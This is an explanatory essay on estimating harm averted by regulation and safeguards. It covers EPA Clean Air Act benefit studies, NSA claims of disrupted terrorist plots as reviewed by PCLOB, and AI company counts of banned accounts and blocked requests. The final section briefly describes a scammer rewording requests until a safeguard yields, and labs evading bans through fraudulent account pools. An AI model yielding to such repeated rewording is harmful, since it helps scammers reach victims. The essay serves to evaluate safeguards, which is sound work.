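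## The US Clean Air Act: estimates of benefits after the fact

The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the US federal government wide powers to limit air pollution from factories, power plants and vehicles. Section 812 of the Act's 1990 amendments requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to report the Act's costs and benefits to Congress, whereas WHO chose to fund its estimate of the lives saved by vaccines. The EPA uses models of pollution and health to estimate how many deaths the Act has prevented.

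### The 1997 study, step by step

The first report, EPA's *The Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act, 1970 to 1990* (1997), compares two scenarios for those years. The control scenario follows what happened. In the no-control scenario, pollution rules stay as strict as they were in 1970 while the population and the economy keep growing.

The EPA first used an economic model to estimate how much each industry would have produced in both scenarios, then estimated the emissions from that production.

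| Pollutant | Reduction in 1990 emissions due to controls | Main reason |
|---|---:|---|
| Lead | 99% | Less lead in petrol |
| Particles emitted directly | 75% | Controls on smokestacks |
| Carbon monoxide | 50% | Vehicle controls |
| Volatile organic compounds | 45% | Vehicle controls |
| Sulphur dioxide | 40% | Scrubbers and cleaner fuel at power plants |
| Nitrogen oxides | 30% | Catalytic converters |

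The EPA then used its emissions estimates to estimate air quality. It took readings from air monitors for the control scenario, and scaled them up by the ratio between its modelled results for the two scenarios to get the no-control figures. Particles were the hardest pollutant to trace to a source, because many of them form in the air from sulphur dioxide and other gases. The EPA estimated that controls had cut the concentration of particles by about 45% by 1990.

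To estimate deaths, the EPA relied mainly on a study by Pope and colleagues (1995), who followed adults in 50 cities from 1982 to 1989 and compared death rates with levels of fine particles. The EPA acknowledged that such a study can't prove by itself that pollution causes the deaths. The size of the effect was also uncertain. Particle levels were higher in earlier decades, so Pope and colleagues may have overestimated the effect by attributing deaths caused by earlier pollution to recent pollution. But some people moved between cities during the study, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

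Finally, the EPA put a money value on each effect. It valued preventing one early death at $4.8 million, the average from 26 studies. Most of these measured how much extra pay workers receive for riskier jobs. The figure reflects how much people value small reductions in their own risk of death, not the price at which they would sell their lives. If 100,000 people would each pay $48 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $4.8 million to avoid one expected death.

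Suppose a city has 8,000 deaths a year, and its monitors show 20 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air. Suppose also that each extra 10 micrograms raises the death rate by 6%. With the EPA's 45% reduction and its value for an early death, the calculation runs as follows:

- **Air quality:** without controls, the level would have been 20 ÷ 0.55, or about 36.4 micrograms.
- **Deaths:** the extra 16.4 micrograms would have raised the death rate by about 10%, which is 800 more deaths a year.
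- **Money:** 800 deaths at $4.8 million each come to about $3.8 billion.

In this calculation, only the monitor reading and the number of recorded deaths are observed. The no-control level, the 800 avoided deaths and the $3.8 billion are inferred, and an error in the no-control level carries through to the other two.

### Results and ranges

The EPA estimated that 205,000 more people nationwide would have died early in 1990 under the no-control scenario. The average person who died early from particles would have lost about 14 years of life.

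| 1970 to 1990, in 1990 dollars | Low | Central | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Benefits | $5.6 trillion | $22.2 trillion | $49.4 trillion |
| Costs | – | $0.523 trillion | – |
| Benefits per dollar of cost | $10.70 | $42 | $94.50 |

The EPA obtained the range by running the calculation thousands of times with randomly chosen values for the health effects and the prices attached to them. The middle 90% of the results fell between the low and high figures. The results varied most with the value assigned to an early death. At the request of its outside reviewers, the EPA also valued the years of life lost instead of counting every death equally, which lowered the central estimate to $14.3 trillion.

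The range leaves out several other uncertainties. The EPA couldn't quantify the possible errors in its emissions and air quality models, and it gave no range for costs because it couldn't tell how accurately companies had reported their spending. It also used only one no-control scenario, so the range, like those for COVID-19 vaccines, does not reflect the choice of baseline.

The total also understates some benefits, because it omits most of the prevented damage to forests and lakes and all the benefits of controlling toxic chemicals such as benzene.

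### Whether 230,000 deaths means one year or thirty

In March 2011 the EPA published a study of the 1990 amendments alone. It compared the country under the amendments with one that had kept the 1970 and 1977 versions of the law but never adopted the 1990 changes. According to EPA's *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act 1990-2020*, the amendments would prevent over 230,000 early deaths in 2020. The benefits that year would be about $2 trillion and the costs $65 billion, a ratio of more than 30 to one. The low estimate of the ratio was about three to one and the high estimate 90 to one.

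The estimate of 230,000 deaths prevented is for the year 2020 alone, though some later articles give it as the total for 1990 to 2020. The EPA's fact sheet on the study, *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* (2015), lists 160,000 adult deaths from particles prevented in 2010 and 230,000 in 2020.

If the annual number rose steadily from zero in 1990 to 160,000 in 2010 and 230,000 in 2020, the total for the thirty years would be about 3.5 million. An article that presents 230,000 as the total understates the EPA's estimate by a factor of about 15.

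It is also easy to make the opposite mistake of applying one year's figure to every year. When the 1997 study came out, the American Lung Association announced in *EPA Report Finds Clean Air Act Saves Lives, Benefits Economy* (1997) that lower pollution prevented more than 200,000 early deaths "each year". The study's figure of 205,000 was for 1990, when the gap between the two scenarios was widest. The annual money value of the benefits rose from $355 billion in 1975 to $1,248 billion in 1990. If prevented deaths followed the same path, there were about 58,000 in 1975 and 2.5 million over the twenty years, compared with the 4.1 million obtained by multiplying 205,000 by twenty.

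The two studies have different baselines, so the 230,000 is not an update of the 205,000 either. The 2020 figures were also forecasts that the EPA made nine years in advance. The only full retrospective study is the one from 1997.

### The argument over the baseline

The 1997 total is so large that the EPA felt a need to defend it. EPA's *Retrospective Study*, a short summary of the report, explains that without controls seven American metropolitan areas would have had more particles in their air than Bangkok, and one more than Delhi. This comparison makes the number of deaths easier to believe but the baseline less plausible, because people in a city with air as bad as Delhi's would probably have demanded action. Watson and colleagues' model of COVID-19 had the same weakness.

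Critics' main objection to the Section 812 studies is that the EPA attributed every improvement in air quality since 1970 to the Act. *Looking Back at 50 Years of the Clean Air Act* (Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues, 2020), a review of research on the Act, reports this criticism. Of its five authors, Richard Morgenstern had helped direct the 1997 study at the EPA, and Maureen Cropper had sat on the panel of outside experts that reviewed it.

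The EPA had conceded much of this in the report. It called the assumption that nobody would have added controls after 1970 an "obvious oversimplification", and noted that California had gone at least as far as the federal law required. Other government departments also questioned how much air quality would have deteriorated without the Act. The EPA was working to a court deadline and published the report without resolving the disagreement.

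In the invented city above, suppose that without the federal law, state rules would have held fine particles to 28 micrograms. The Act would then have averted about 380 deaths a year instead of 800. The city's actual air quality and number of deaths are the same in both cases.

The EPA first replied that any guess about what the states would have done would be too speculative to be credible. This defence is weak because assuming the states would have done nothing is also a guess, and an extreme one. The EPA could have shown results for two or three different guesses.

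The EPA's second and better reply was that the study counts the costs of state, local and voluntary controls as well as their benefits, so it can be read as an estimate for all air pollution control rather than for the Act alone. If states would have adopted half of the controls anyway, the Act should be credited with neither the benefits nor the costs of that half. The ratio of benefits to costs would still change if the states had picked the cheapest and most useful controls first. The EPA also argued that federal law had done things states could not easily do alone, such as dealing with pollution that crosses state borders and discouraging states from attracting factories with lax rules.

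The conclusion that benefits exceeded costs can hold even if the baseline is very uncertain. If the Act produced only a tenth of the low estimate of $5.6 trillion in benefits but all of the costs, the benefits would be $560 billion and the costs $523 billion. Provided that particles do cause early deaths, the study therefore supports the claim that cleaning the air was worth the money much better than it supports the figure of 205,000 deaths.

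Even a reliable estimate of total benefits would not show which rules were worthwhile. Most of the benefits came from reducing lead and particles, and the EPA acknowledged that it had no evidence on whether the benefits of other parts of the programme exceeded their costs. Aldy and colleagues report that critics make the same complaint and point out that a different mix of rules might have achieved more for the same money.

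### Comparing places with stricter and looser rules

Economists have tried to avoid the invented baseline by comparing places that the law treated differently. The Act sets national limits for common pollutants, and counties that exceed a limit face stricter rules. A company building a factory in such a county has to install cleaner equipment and offset its new emissions with reductions nearby. Counties that meet the limit can serve as a comparison group.

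Suppose pollution falls from 90 to 60 units in a county with the stricter rules, and from 70 to 60 in a similar county without them. Pollution in the first county fell by 30 units, but it would probably have fallen by 10 without the stricter rules, so their estimated effect is a reduction of 20 units. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The second county serves the same purpose as the no-control scenario in the EPA's study, but its air can be measured.

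This method can mislead because counties don't exceed the limit at random, and the dirtier ones might have improved faster anyway. Factories can also move, which is another case of substitution. If one moved from the first county to the second and raised pollution there by 5 units, the second county would otherwise have improved by 15. The rules then reduced pollution by 15 units in the first county and raised it by 5 in the second, a net reduction of 10. The simple comparison still gives 20 because it counts the relocated pollution twice, as a reduction in the first county and as a smaller improvement in the second.

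Aldy and colleagues reviewed more than three dozen published studies of federal air rules, most of which used comparisons of this kind or detailed economic models. They found that trading schemes, in which companies buy and sell a limited number of permits to pollute, had cut emissions further and more cheaply than conventional rules, though they fell short of the textbook ideal. But most studies measured only one result of a rule, such as emissions or jobs. No rigorous study of this sort existed for some categories of regulation, including the limits on car exhaust, which applied nationwide and so left no American counties without them for comparison. Aldy and colleagues concluded that comparing the total benefits and costs of the Act is "beyond present capabilities".

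That conclusion is much more cautious than the EPA's, but it does not contradict the EPA's claim that benefits exceeded costs. County comparisons leave out the effects the law had everywhere at once, which may be most of its effects. Adding up their results would therefore understate the total benefit, while the EPA's method probably overstates it.

A law that applied only to AI models above a certain size would also create a comparison group of models just below the threshold. There would be far fewer of these models than there are counties, and developers could choose to stay below the threshold.

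Another way to check the EPA and other regulators is to compare their predictions for a rule with what happened afterwards. Resources for the Future, an environmental economics research institute in Washington, assembled 34 such outcomes across 24 regulations and found a slight tendency to overestimate both benefits and costs. Both errors can have the same cause, since a rule that affects fewer factories than expected will cost less and achieve less. The result is mildly reassuring about regulators' forecasts and counts against the suspicion that agencies routinely exaggerate benefits and play down costs. But researchers can only examine regulations that left good records, and forecasts may have been worse for the others.

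### Why toxic chemicals are so hard to study

Air toxics are chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that can cause cancer and other diseases even in small amounts. The 1990 amendments listed 189 of them for new standards. Existing factories had to control their emissions as tightly as the best-performing 12% of plants in their industry.

To estimate how many cancers these standards prevented, a researcher would first need to know how much of each chemical was in the air beforehand. Missing measurements can't be taken now, and the EPA reported in 1997 that monitors covered only a handful of air toxics and that its emissions records were limited and inconsistent.

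There is also no obvious comparison group, because each standard covers the major plants in an industry nationwide. The plants that already met the standard are the cleanest ones, and they probably differ from the rest in other ways. A filter installed for a toxic chemical may capture ordinary particles too, so a drop in either pollutant could explain any improvement in health nearby.

The last difficulty is that the effect is small. The EPA estimated in 1990 that air toxics might cause 1,000 to 3,000 cancers a year. The United States then had about a million new cancer cases a year, and tumours can take decades to appear. Even if the standards had prevented every cancer caused by air toxics, national cancer statistics would hardly have changed.

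The EPA made some estimates of the cancers that earlier controls on air toxics had prevented, but it judged the data too poor and left them out of its main results. The monetary total therefore includes no benefit from these controls, and a reader who sees only that total could easily conclude that they achieved nothing.

### The ozone layer

The estimate of what would have happened to the ozone layer without a treaty is better supported than the EPA's estimate. The ozone layer shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, and in the 1987 Montreal Protocol countries agreed to phase out the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related gases that were destroying it. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which production of these gases had instead grown by 3% a year. In their model, 17% of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. Like the EPA's study, the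 simulation relies on an assumption about what people would have done, and a lower growth rate would delay the damage. But the link between the gases and ozone loss is supported by chemical reactions that scientists have measured in the laboratory and by the ozone hole they have watched form over Antarctica. Ozone loss on that scale has few other causes, so there is little dispute about how much of the benefit to attribute to the treaty. Converting the ozone estimate into cancers or deaths averted would bring back many of the uncertainties in the EPA's study.

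### The EPA stops putting a price on health

Besides its reports to Congress, the EPA analyses the costs and benefits of each major new rule before adopting it. For decades, the largest benefit in these analyses was usually fewer early deaths from fine particles. In 2024, for example, the EPA tightened its limit on fine particles and predicted that this would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 and yield as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent.

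According to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), the EPA published a rule on pollution from gas turbines on 12 January 2026. In the accompanying analysis, it announced that it would no longer put a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ground-level ozone, which damages the lungs. It continued to put a money value on the costs to industry.

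Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* sets out the agency's reasons and answers them. The EPA argued that its earlier estimates had given the public a false sense of precision, especially because it had published single figures. It also questioned whether cleaning air that already meets the national limits brings much benefit, and objected that the benefits of reducing particles had often justified rules aimed at other pollutants.

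The institute replied that the EPA had published ranges and tests of its assumptions for decades, and that panels of outside scientists had repeatedly approved its methods. The environmental economists who wrote the reply produce such estimates themselves, so they have a stake in the argument, but the published record supports them on this point. Even the 1997 study gave a range whose highest figure was almost nine times the lowest. The EPA's complaint applies more to its publicity than to its analyses. The $77 that it advertised in 2024 was the top of a range, and most people who read the press release would not have seen the bottom.

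The argument about air that already meets the limits is stronger, because as air gets cleaner, more of the estimated benefit comes from pollution levels for which there is less evidence. The EPA acknowledged in 2024 that it was less sure of the relationship between particle levels and harm below about 8 micrograms per cubic metre. But it also found no sign of a level below which particles are harmless, and some recent research suggests that each microgram does more harm in clean air than in dirty air. The uncertainty justifies a wider range of estimates, which could extend upwards as well as downwards.

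Some rules also reduce pollutants they do not target, and a death averted is worth the same whichever pollutant would have caused it. Where most of a rule's benefit comes from reducing particles, it is reasonable to ask whether a rule aimed directly at particles would be cheaper, but an analyst can only answer that by counting the benefit from particles.

The agency was also much less strict about costs. Resources for the Future found that in the turbine analysis, the agency spent only six lines on uncertainty about costs and gave no range, though it acknowledged that it may have overestimated them. If uncertainty justified leaving out a dollar value for benefits, it would also justify leaving one out for costs.

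The EPA denied that it was ignoring health, and its administrator, Lee Zeldin, wrote that it would still consider lives saved when setting limits (ABC News, 2026). According to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), the agency promised to resume valuing the benefits once its models met "rigorous" standards. However, Health Policy Watch found no analysis of health benefits in the turbine rule, with or without a money value. The rule's analysis gives tonnes of pollution, and few readers can weigh tonnes of nitrogen oxides against millions of dollars. In practice, a benefit without a money value is likely to count as zero, as the benefits of controlling air toxics did in 1997.

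### What a legal duty to count achieved

Section 812 did not prevent this change, because analyses of individual rules rest mainly on presidents' executive orders, not that section. But the EPA's record under Section 812 suggests that a stronger law might not have prevented it either. The section calls for a new forward-looking study every two years, and EPA's *The Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act, 1990 to 2010* (1999) announced a plan to do so. That schedule would have produced eleven studies between 1999 and 2019, but Aldy and colleagues count only two, from 1999 and 2011.

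Without this duty, the EPA might never have attempted the 1997 study, which it finished under a court deadline. Congress also required the agency to consult outside experts, who asked for a second estimate based on years of life. That estimate was a third lower. But the law let the EPA choose the baseline for a study of its own work. An agency that supports its rules has a reason to choose a baseline that makes them look effective, and if it wants to repeal them, it has a reason not to count at all.

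A stricter law could require the EPA to give benefits in the same units as costs wherever published methods allow, to show results for more than one baseline, and to let an outside body do the work if the agency misses a deadline, though these requirements would not ensure that Congress reads the results.

Outsiders can already make some of these estimates themselves, because the EPA's health-benefits software is public. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated the effects of the EPA's decisions that year to repeal greenhouse gas standards for cars and power plants, and of its plan to weaken other limits on car exhaust. These standards also reduce particles and ozone. The institute calculated that the changes would cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050, or about 5,000 a year. For the power plant standards alone, it valued the lost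 health benefits at more than double the savings the EPA had claimed. The estimate depends on forecasts of electricity demand and car sales decades ahead, so it is no more certain than the EPA's old ones were, and the agency does not have to respond to it.

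## The NSA's claim of 54 disrupted terrorist events

In June 2013, US officials said that two National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programmes had helped disrupt more than 50 terrorist plots and related activities. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had just revealed the programmes to the press. Outsiders could not check the officials' claim because the evidence was classified, whereas they can rerun the EPA's health calculations with its public software.

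Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the NSA collected the numbers, times and durations of most Americans' phone calls, but not what people said, and kept these records for five years. An analyst who had grounds to link a number to a terrorist group could see every number it had had contact with, those numbers' contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. The NSA approved fewer than 300 numbers for such searches in 2012.

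Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the NSA read the emails and listened to the calls of particular foreigners outside the United States, and American companies were legally required to help. The NSA had 89,138 such targets in 2013.

### From "contributed" to "defended"

General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, first made the claim in detail at a hearing of the House Select Intelligence Committee (2013) on 18 June. He said that the programmes, together with other intelligence, had helped prevent potential terrorist events "over 50 times since 9/11". Later that month, Alexander (2013) put the exact number at 54 in *Remarks by GEN Keith Alexander*. Of these, 42 were plots and 12 were cases of material support for terrorism, such as sending money. Thirteen had a link to the United States, while 25 were in Europe, 11 in Asia and five in Africa. Section 702 played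 a role in 53 events and the phone records in 12, so at least 11 involved both.

Alexander first said that the programmes had "contributed to our understanding" in the 54 cases and had helped enable the disruption of plots in many of them. A few minutes later he spoke of 54 "terrorist activities disrupted", and then said, "We have defended the nation 54 times, and our allies". Other officials dropped the qualifications too. Time's *Usefulness of NSA Mass Surveillance ‘Overblown’* quotes President Obama telling an audience in Berlin that the information had averted at least 50 threats. A Defense Department news story, *NSA Chief* (2013), said in its headline that surveillance had "stopped" more than 50 plots.

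At the June hearing, Congressman Jim Himes asked how many of the events would have occurred without the phone records. Alexander answered that Section 702 had been critical in about half of all the cases, but said only that the phone records had contributed to most of the events with a domestic link. Sean Joyce, the FBI's deputy director, said Himes had asked "an almost impossible question". But the NSA had already made a similar judgement about bulk email records, which Alexander said in his speech it had stopped collecting in 2011 because they were not useful enough in preventing attacks.

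### What the phone records added

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) answered Himes's question for all 12 phone-record cases. The board (PCLOB) is an independent agency with five members from both parties. It read classified files on each case and asked the intelligence agencies follow-up questions. The agencies checked its draft account of the facts but not its conclusions.

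PCLOB asked what the records had achieved in each case and whether investigators could have achieved the same by requesting the records of particular phone numbers. It was therefore comparing the programme with what the FBI could have done using its other powers, including subpoenas and national security letters (demands for records that do not need a judge's approval). This is the right comparison because the FBI would have kept those powers if the programme had ended.

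Bulk collection had advantages over individual requests. Analysts could search the records almost instantly, whereas a request might take days. The NSA had five years of records, while phone companies had to keep theirs for only 18 months. A search also showed indirect contacts that investigators might never have thought to pursue. PCLOB looked for cases where these advantages had mattered, and sorted the possible benefits into seven kinds.

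| Possible benefit of the phone records | Cases out of 12 |
|---|---:|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no US phone contacts | 5 |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects | 7 |
| Helping to set priorities in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
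| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

The numbers add up to more than 12 because some cases had more than one benefit. PCLOB found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In most of the seven cases where the records added or confirmed details, the FBI had obtained the same information independently.

The five cases in the first row also conflict with Alexander's description. He counted all 12 phone-record cases among the 13 events with a US link, but in these five the records helped investigators rule out such a link.

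### The subway plot and the stock exchange plot

Officials' main example was a plan to bomb the New York subway in September 2009. The NSA was monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan under Section 702 when someone in the United States wrote to him, urgently asking how to mix explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him as he drove to New York. Zazi learned, partly from an imam whom investigators had questioned, that the authorities were watching him, and he gave up the plan. Agents then found bomb components in Queens.

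The phone records produced one concrete result, a previously unknown number belonging to Adis Medunjanin, one of Zazi's accomplices. The FBI already knew from other sources that Medunjanin was involved. The FBI did not arrest him until January 2010, so PCLOB saw no sign that the speed of the search had helped. The phone records did not lead agents to the apartments where they found the bomb components.

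Alexander presented the subway case as a success for both programmes. He acknowledged that Section 702 had provided the initial tip, but said the phone search had produced information that helped the FBI stop the plot. Most of the public controversy was about the phone records, because they covered nearly everyone. The case is good evidence for monitoring a known al-Qaeda courier's email, but almost none for collecting a whole country's phone records.

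Officials also cited a plan to bomb the New York Stock Exchange. The NSA found an American contact of an extremist in Yemen, again through Section 702, and the phone records only repeated connections that the FBI had found by other means. When a congressman asked whether the plot was serious, Joyce replied that the jury must have thought so, since everyone involved was convicted. But PCLOB wrote in July 2014 that the men had pleaded guilty to supporting al-Qaeda, and that the plot was at an early stage and they had already abandoned it. The arrests therefore could not have averted the bombing, though they may have prevented something else.

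### The partial exception

In 2007 the NSA was tracking a phone number in Somalia associated with al-Shabaab, an armed group allied with al-Qaeda. Phone records linked it indirectly to a number in San Diego. The NSA told the FBI, which found that the San Diego number belonged to Basaaly Moalin. The FBI had investigated Moalin several years earlier but closed the case for lack of information. It reopened the investigation, and in 2013 Moalin and three other men were convicted of sending money to al-Shabaab.

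This is the only case in which PCLOB thought the phone records had arguably identified an unknown suspect, but it still doubted that bulk collection was necessary. The San Diego number was already connected to other FBI investigations, so agents might have noticed it anyway. The NSA had also started with a known Somali number, so the government could have asked phone companies which American numbers had been in contact with it. Because Moalin's link to that number was indirect, finding him this way would probably have taken at least two rounds of requests. PCLOB acknowledged that conventional methods might have been slower or less likely to find him.

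The phone records therefore changed what the FBI did in this case, and perhaps the outcome. But prosecutors did not accuse the men of planning an attack, so the harm averted was further payments to al-Shabaab.

### A check using public records

New America, a Washington think tank, tested the claim without access to classified files. Its researchers studied 225 people whom the United States had charged with terrorism since the September 2001 attacks and who had been recruited or inspired by al-Qaeda or similar groups. According to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Review Of Terrorism Cases Finds NSA Spying Helped Very Little* (2014), they used court records and news coverage to find out how each investigation began.

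Most investigations began with traditional methods, such as informants, tips from local communities and targeted intelligence operations. SC Magazine's *Study* reports that NSA surveillance prompted the investigation in 7.5% of cases, and that bulk phone records played a notable role in 1.8%. Those percentages correspond to about 17 and four people. Four men were convicted in the Moalin case, so the 1.8% may come from that investigation alone.

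Unlike the NSA's count of 54, New America's figures have a denominator. The agency listed cases in which its programmes had helped, but did not say how many terrorism investigations there had been or how often its leads had produced nothing useful.

The study has serious limits, and a critic writing in Lawfare called it "fatally flawed". Prosecutors may not mention a classified tip in court, so public records could understate the NSA's role. This is a bigger problem for Section 702 than for the phone records, where PCLOB read the classified files and reached much the same conclusion. The study also covered only people charged in the United States, whereas 41 of the 54 events had no US link.

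### The stronger record of Section 702

PCLOB's July 2014 report on Section 702 was much more favourable. The board reviewed most of the original 54 cases and some newer ones. In about 30 of them, information from Section 702 was the "initial catalyst" that identified unknown terrorists or plots. In about 20 others, it supported an existing investigation. About 40 of the cases concerned only foreign countries. In total, the cases led to well over 100 arrests.

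The board concluded that Section 702 had directly enabled governments to stop specific attacks. But the board did not endorse the claim of 54 disrupted plots, as a news article archived by News Sniffer noted. Alexander told Himes that Section 702 was critical in about half the cases, which was much closer to the board's findings than his statement that the NSA had defended the nation 54 times.

Even 30 is not a count of attacks averted, because some plots might have collapsed anyway and investigators might have discovered others by another route. PCLOB accepted that monitoring the same foreigners under individual court orders might sometimes have worked. But applications often took weeks and required stronger evidence, so the government would have been able to monitor fewer people and might have missed important messages. Zazi sent his emails only days before he planned to attack. The al-Qaeda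 courier who received them might well have qualified for an individual order, but the NSA would have needed the order before the emails arrived.

### The case for keeping the phone records

Two of PCLOB's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, opposed shutting down the phone records programme. Brand argued that a preventive programme should not have to prove that it has already stopped an attack. Its main benefit was that the records would be available immediately if another large plot emerged. Some officials compared the programme to a burglar alarm or fire insurance, which can be worth having even if there has never been a break-in or fire.

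This is a reasonable argument about rare disasters, because seven years without a success is weak evidence about an emergency that might come once in several decades. But there was some evidence of how the programme performed in urgent cases. In four investigations, the NSA quickly passed numbers from the phone records to the FBI, but the information did not help to disrupt an attack in any of them. The programme also gave no warning of the subway plot or of the failed bombings of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 and of Times Square in 2010.

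Brand also argued that the records could have helped prevent the attacks of September 2001. In early 2000 the NSA listened to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker, without knowing that he was in San Diego. A search of American phone records for the safe house's number could have located him. The majority replied that the government already knew that number and could have asked phone companies for calls to or from it. The CIA also knew that Mihdhar had a US visa but did not tell the FBI or put him on a watchlist. Brand's example shows that checking phone records could have been valuable, but not that the NSA needed everyone's records.

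Cook objected that the majority put too much weight on foiled attacks. A tool that rules out a US link can save investigators from chasing false leads, and one that confirms other intelligence helps them decide where to concentrate. A count of foiled plots misses these benefits. The Zazi investigation occupied more than 100 agents from the Denver office alone, so eliminating a false alarm of that size could free many people for other work. However, a phone search can't rule out contact by other means, and Zazi had contacted the courier by email.

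The agencies could have measured this kind of value, for example by recording how long it took to rule out a US link using the phone records and using individual requests. Cook recommended that they develop such measures. She also agreed with the majority that the government had not shown that the programme, as it then operated, justified its risks to privacy.

### Who could read the files

A careful listener at the June hearing could have noticed that the subway investigation began with an email, not a phone record. But only someone with access to the files could have learned that the FBI already knew about Medunjanin, or that five of the 12 successes were findings of no US connection. Members of the congressional intelligence committees received the classified list in June 2013, but the public got no detailed assessment of it until PCLOB reported seven months later.

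PCLOB was independent of the NSA, although it was part of the executive branch and the president appointed its members. It had only one full-time member, four part-time members and two permanent staff. The public still has to trust its judgement about most of the cases, because the January report describes only four of the 12 in detail. But the board used the same kind of access to criticise one programme and praise the other, so it is harder to dismiss either report as the work of committed opponents or defenders of surveillance. AI companies that publish their own accounts of disrupted misuse could let outside reviewers read the underlying cases in the same way.

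PCLOB voted three to two to recommend ending the bulk collection of phone records. Congress later ended the collection through the USA FREEDOM Act, as PCLOB noted in its review of the government's response to its recommendations.

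## Counts of blocked requests, removed content and banned accounts

The NSA's disputed count covered 54 events, but AI companies publish counts in the millions. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, lists 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 on its enforcement page, *Platform Security* (2025). Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. In those six months users filed 398,000 appeals, and the company reversed 42,000 bans.

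| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1,100,000 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

The figures in the last row do not show that Anthropic now prevents ten times as much harm as in 2024, or that Claude attracts ten times as much abuse.

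### Why the number of bans rose

Several changes could have produced the increase, alone or together:

- More people use Claude, and the same share of them break the rules.
- A larger share of users break the rules.
- Anthropic detects violations that it used to miss.
- Anthropic bans more accounts for fraud, or for signing up from countries where it does not offer Claude.
- The same people open new accounts after each ban, so one person adds many bans to the total.

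Anthropic doesn't publish the reasons for the bans or the number of users alongside its ban counts, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. Bans fell by 37% in early 2025, and abuse probably didn't fall that much, which is a reason not to treat bans as a measure of abuse.

The stated grounds for a ban also widened. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) mentioned only violations of the company's usage policy, which covers what people may do with Claude. In January 2026 Anthropic added violations of its terms of service and its supported regions policy. The total can therefore include both a student banned for signing up from an unsupported country to get help with homework and a criminal banned for using Claude to break into a company's network.

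There is good evidence that fraud and repeat sign-ups add to the number of bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes resellers that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards, then sell access to people in unsupported countries. Some of their customers are Chinese AI labs that use Claude's answers to train their own models. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic also bans accounts that fail an identity check. But the account numbers it gives for four of these labs add up to only about 12,000, or roughly 0.1% of the 11.4 million bans, so these cases don't establish how many bans mass sign-ups explain.

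The appeals data suggest otherwise. The share of banned users who appealed stayed at about 3.5%, but it should have fallen if most of the additional bans had hit automated accounts that nobody cared about. The share of appeals that succeeded also tripled. The new enforcement may have caught many real customers by mistake, or resellers, who lose money with every banned account, may file appeals in bulk and sometimes win.

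Appeals also give a rough idea of how many bans were mistakes. If every reversal was correct and nobody else deserved one, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts. If users who did not appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the number would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably much closer to 42,000, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. Anthropic could check by reviewing a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed.

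On the same page, a simple breakdown by detection method helps explain a rise in reports. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child abuse material, in the first half of 2026. It had reported 5,005 pieces of content in the previous half-year, though the two units may not match exactly. The company attributes 12,614 of the new reports to matches with known images and 2,018 to software that recognises uncatalogued images, so that software accounts for at most about a fifth of the increase.

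### From a block to averted harm

A block can be a refused request, a removed post or a banned account. To get from a number of blocks to an amount of averted harm, an analyst needs four more values:

**averted harm = blocks × harmful intent × success × no substitute × harm**

Harmful intent is the share of blocks that stopped someone who meant to do harm. Success is the share of those people who would have succeeded without the block. The next value is the share of this smaller group who had no other tool or route, and the last is the average harm each of them would have done. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical safeguards.

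| | Filter for scam messages | Monitor for attacks on hospitals |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blocks | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| Harmful intent | 1% | 50% |
| Success without the block | 2% | 10% |
| No substitute | 5% | 50% |
| Harm per success | $500 | $20 million |
| **Averted harm** | **$5,000** | **$10 million** |

Of the million scam blocks, 10,000 stopped real scammers. Of those scammers, 200 would have succeeded, and 10 of the 200 had no other way to write the message. A company that ran both safeguards would announce 1,000,020 blocks, and the hospital monitor's 20 would account for 99.95% of the averted harm. If that monitor began to miss a quarter of the attacks, the announced number would fall by five.

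Only the number of blocks is an observation. If each of the other four values could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction. The $10 million is also an average over many possible outcomes. With these numbers, there is about a 60% chance that the 20 blocks averted nothing, because each attacker would either have failed anyway or found another way to succeed.

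Repeated attempts make the count still less informative. Suppose a scammer asks for a scam message, rewords the request after each block, and gets the message on the 41st try. The company records 40 blocks even though its safeguards failed to stop the scammer.

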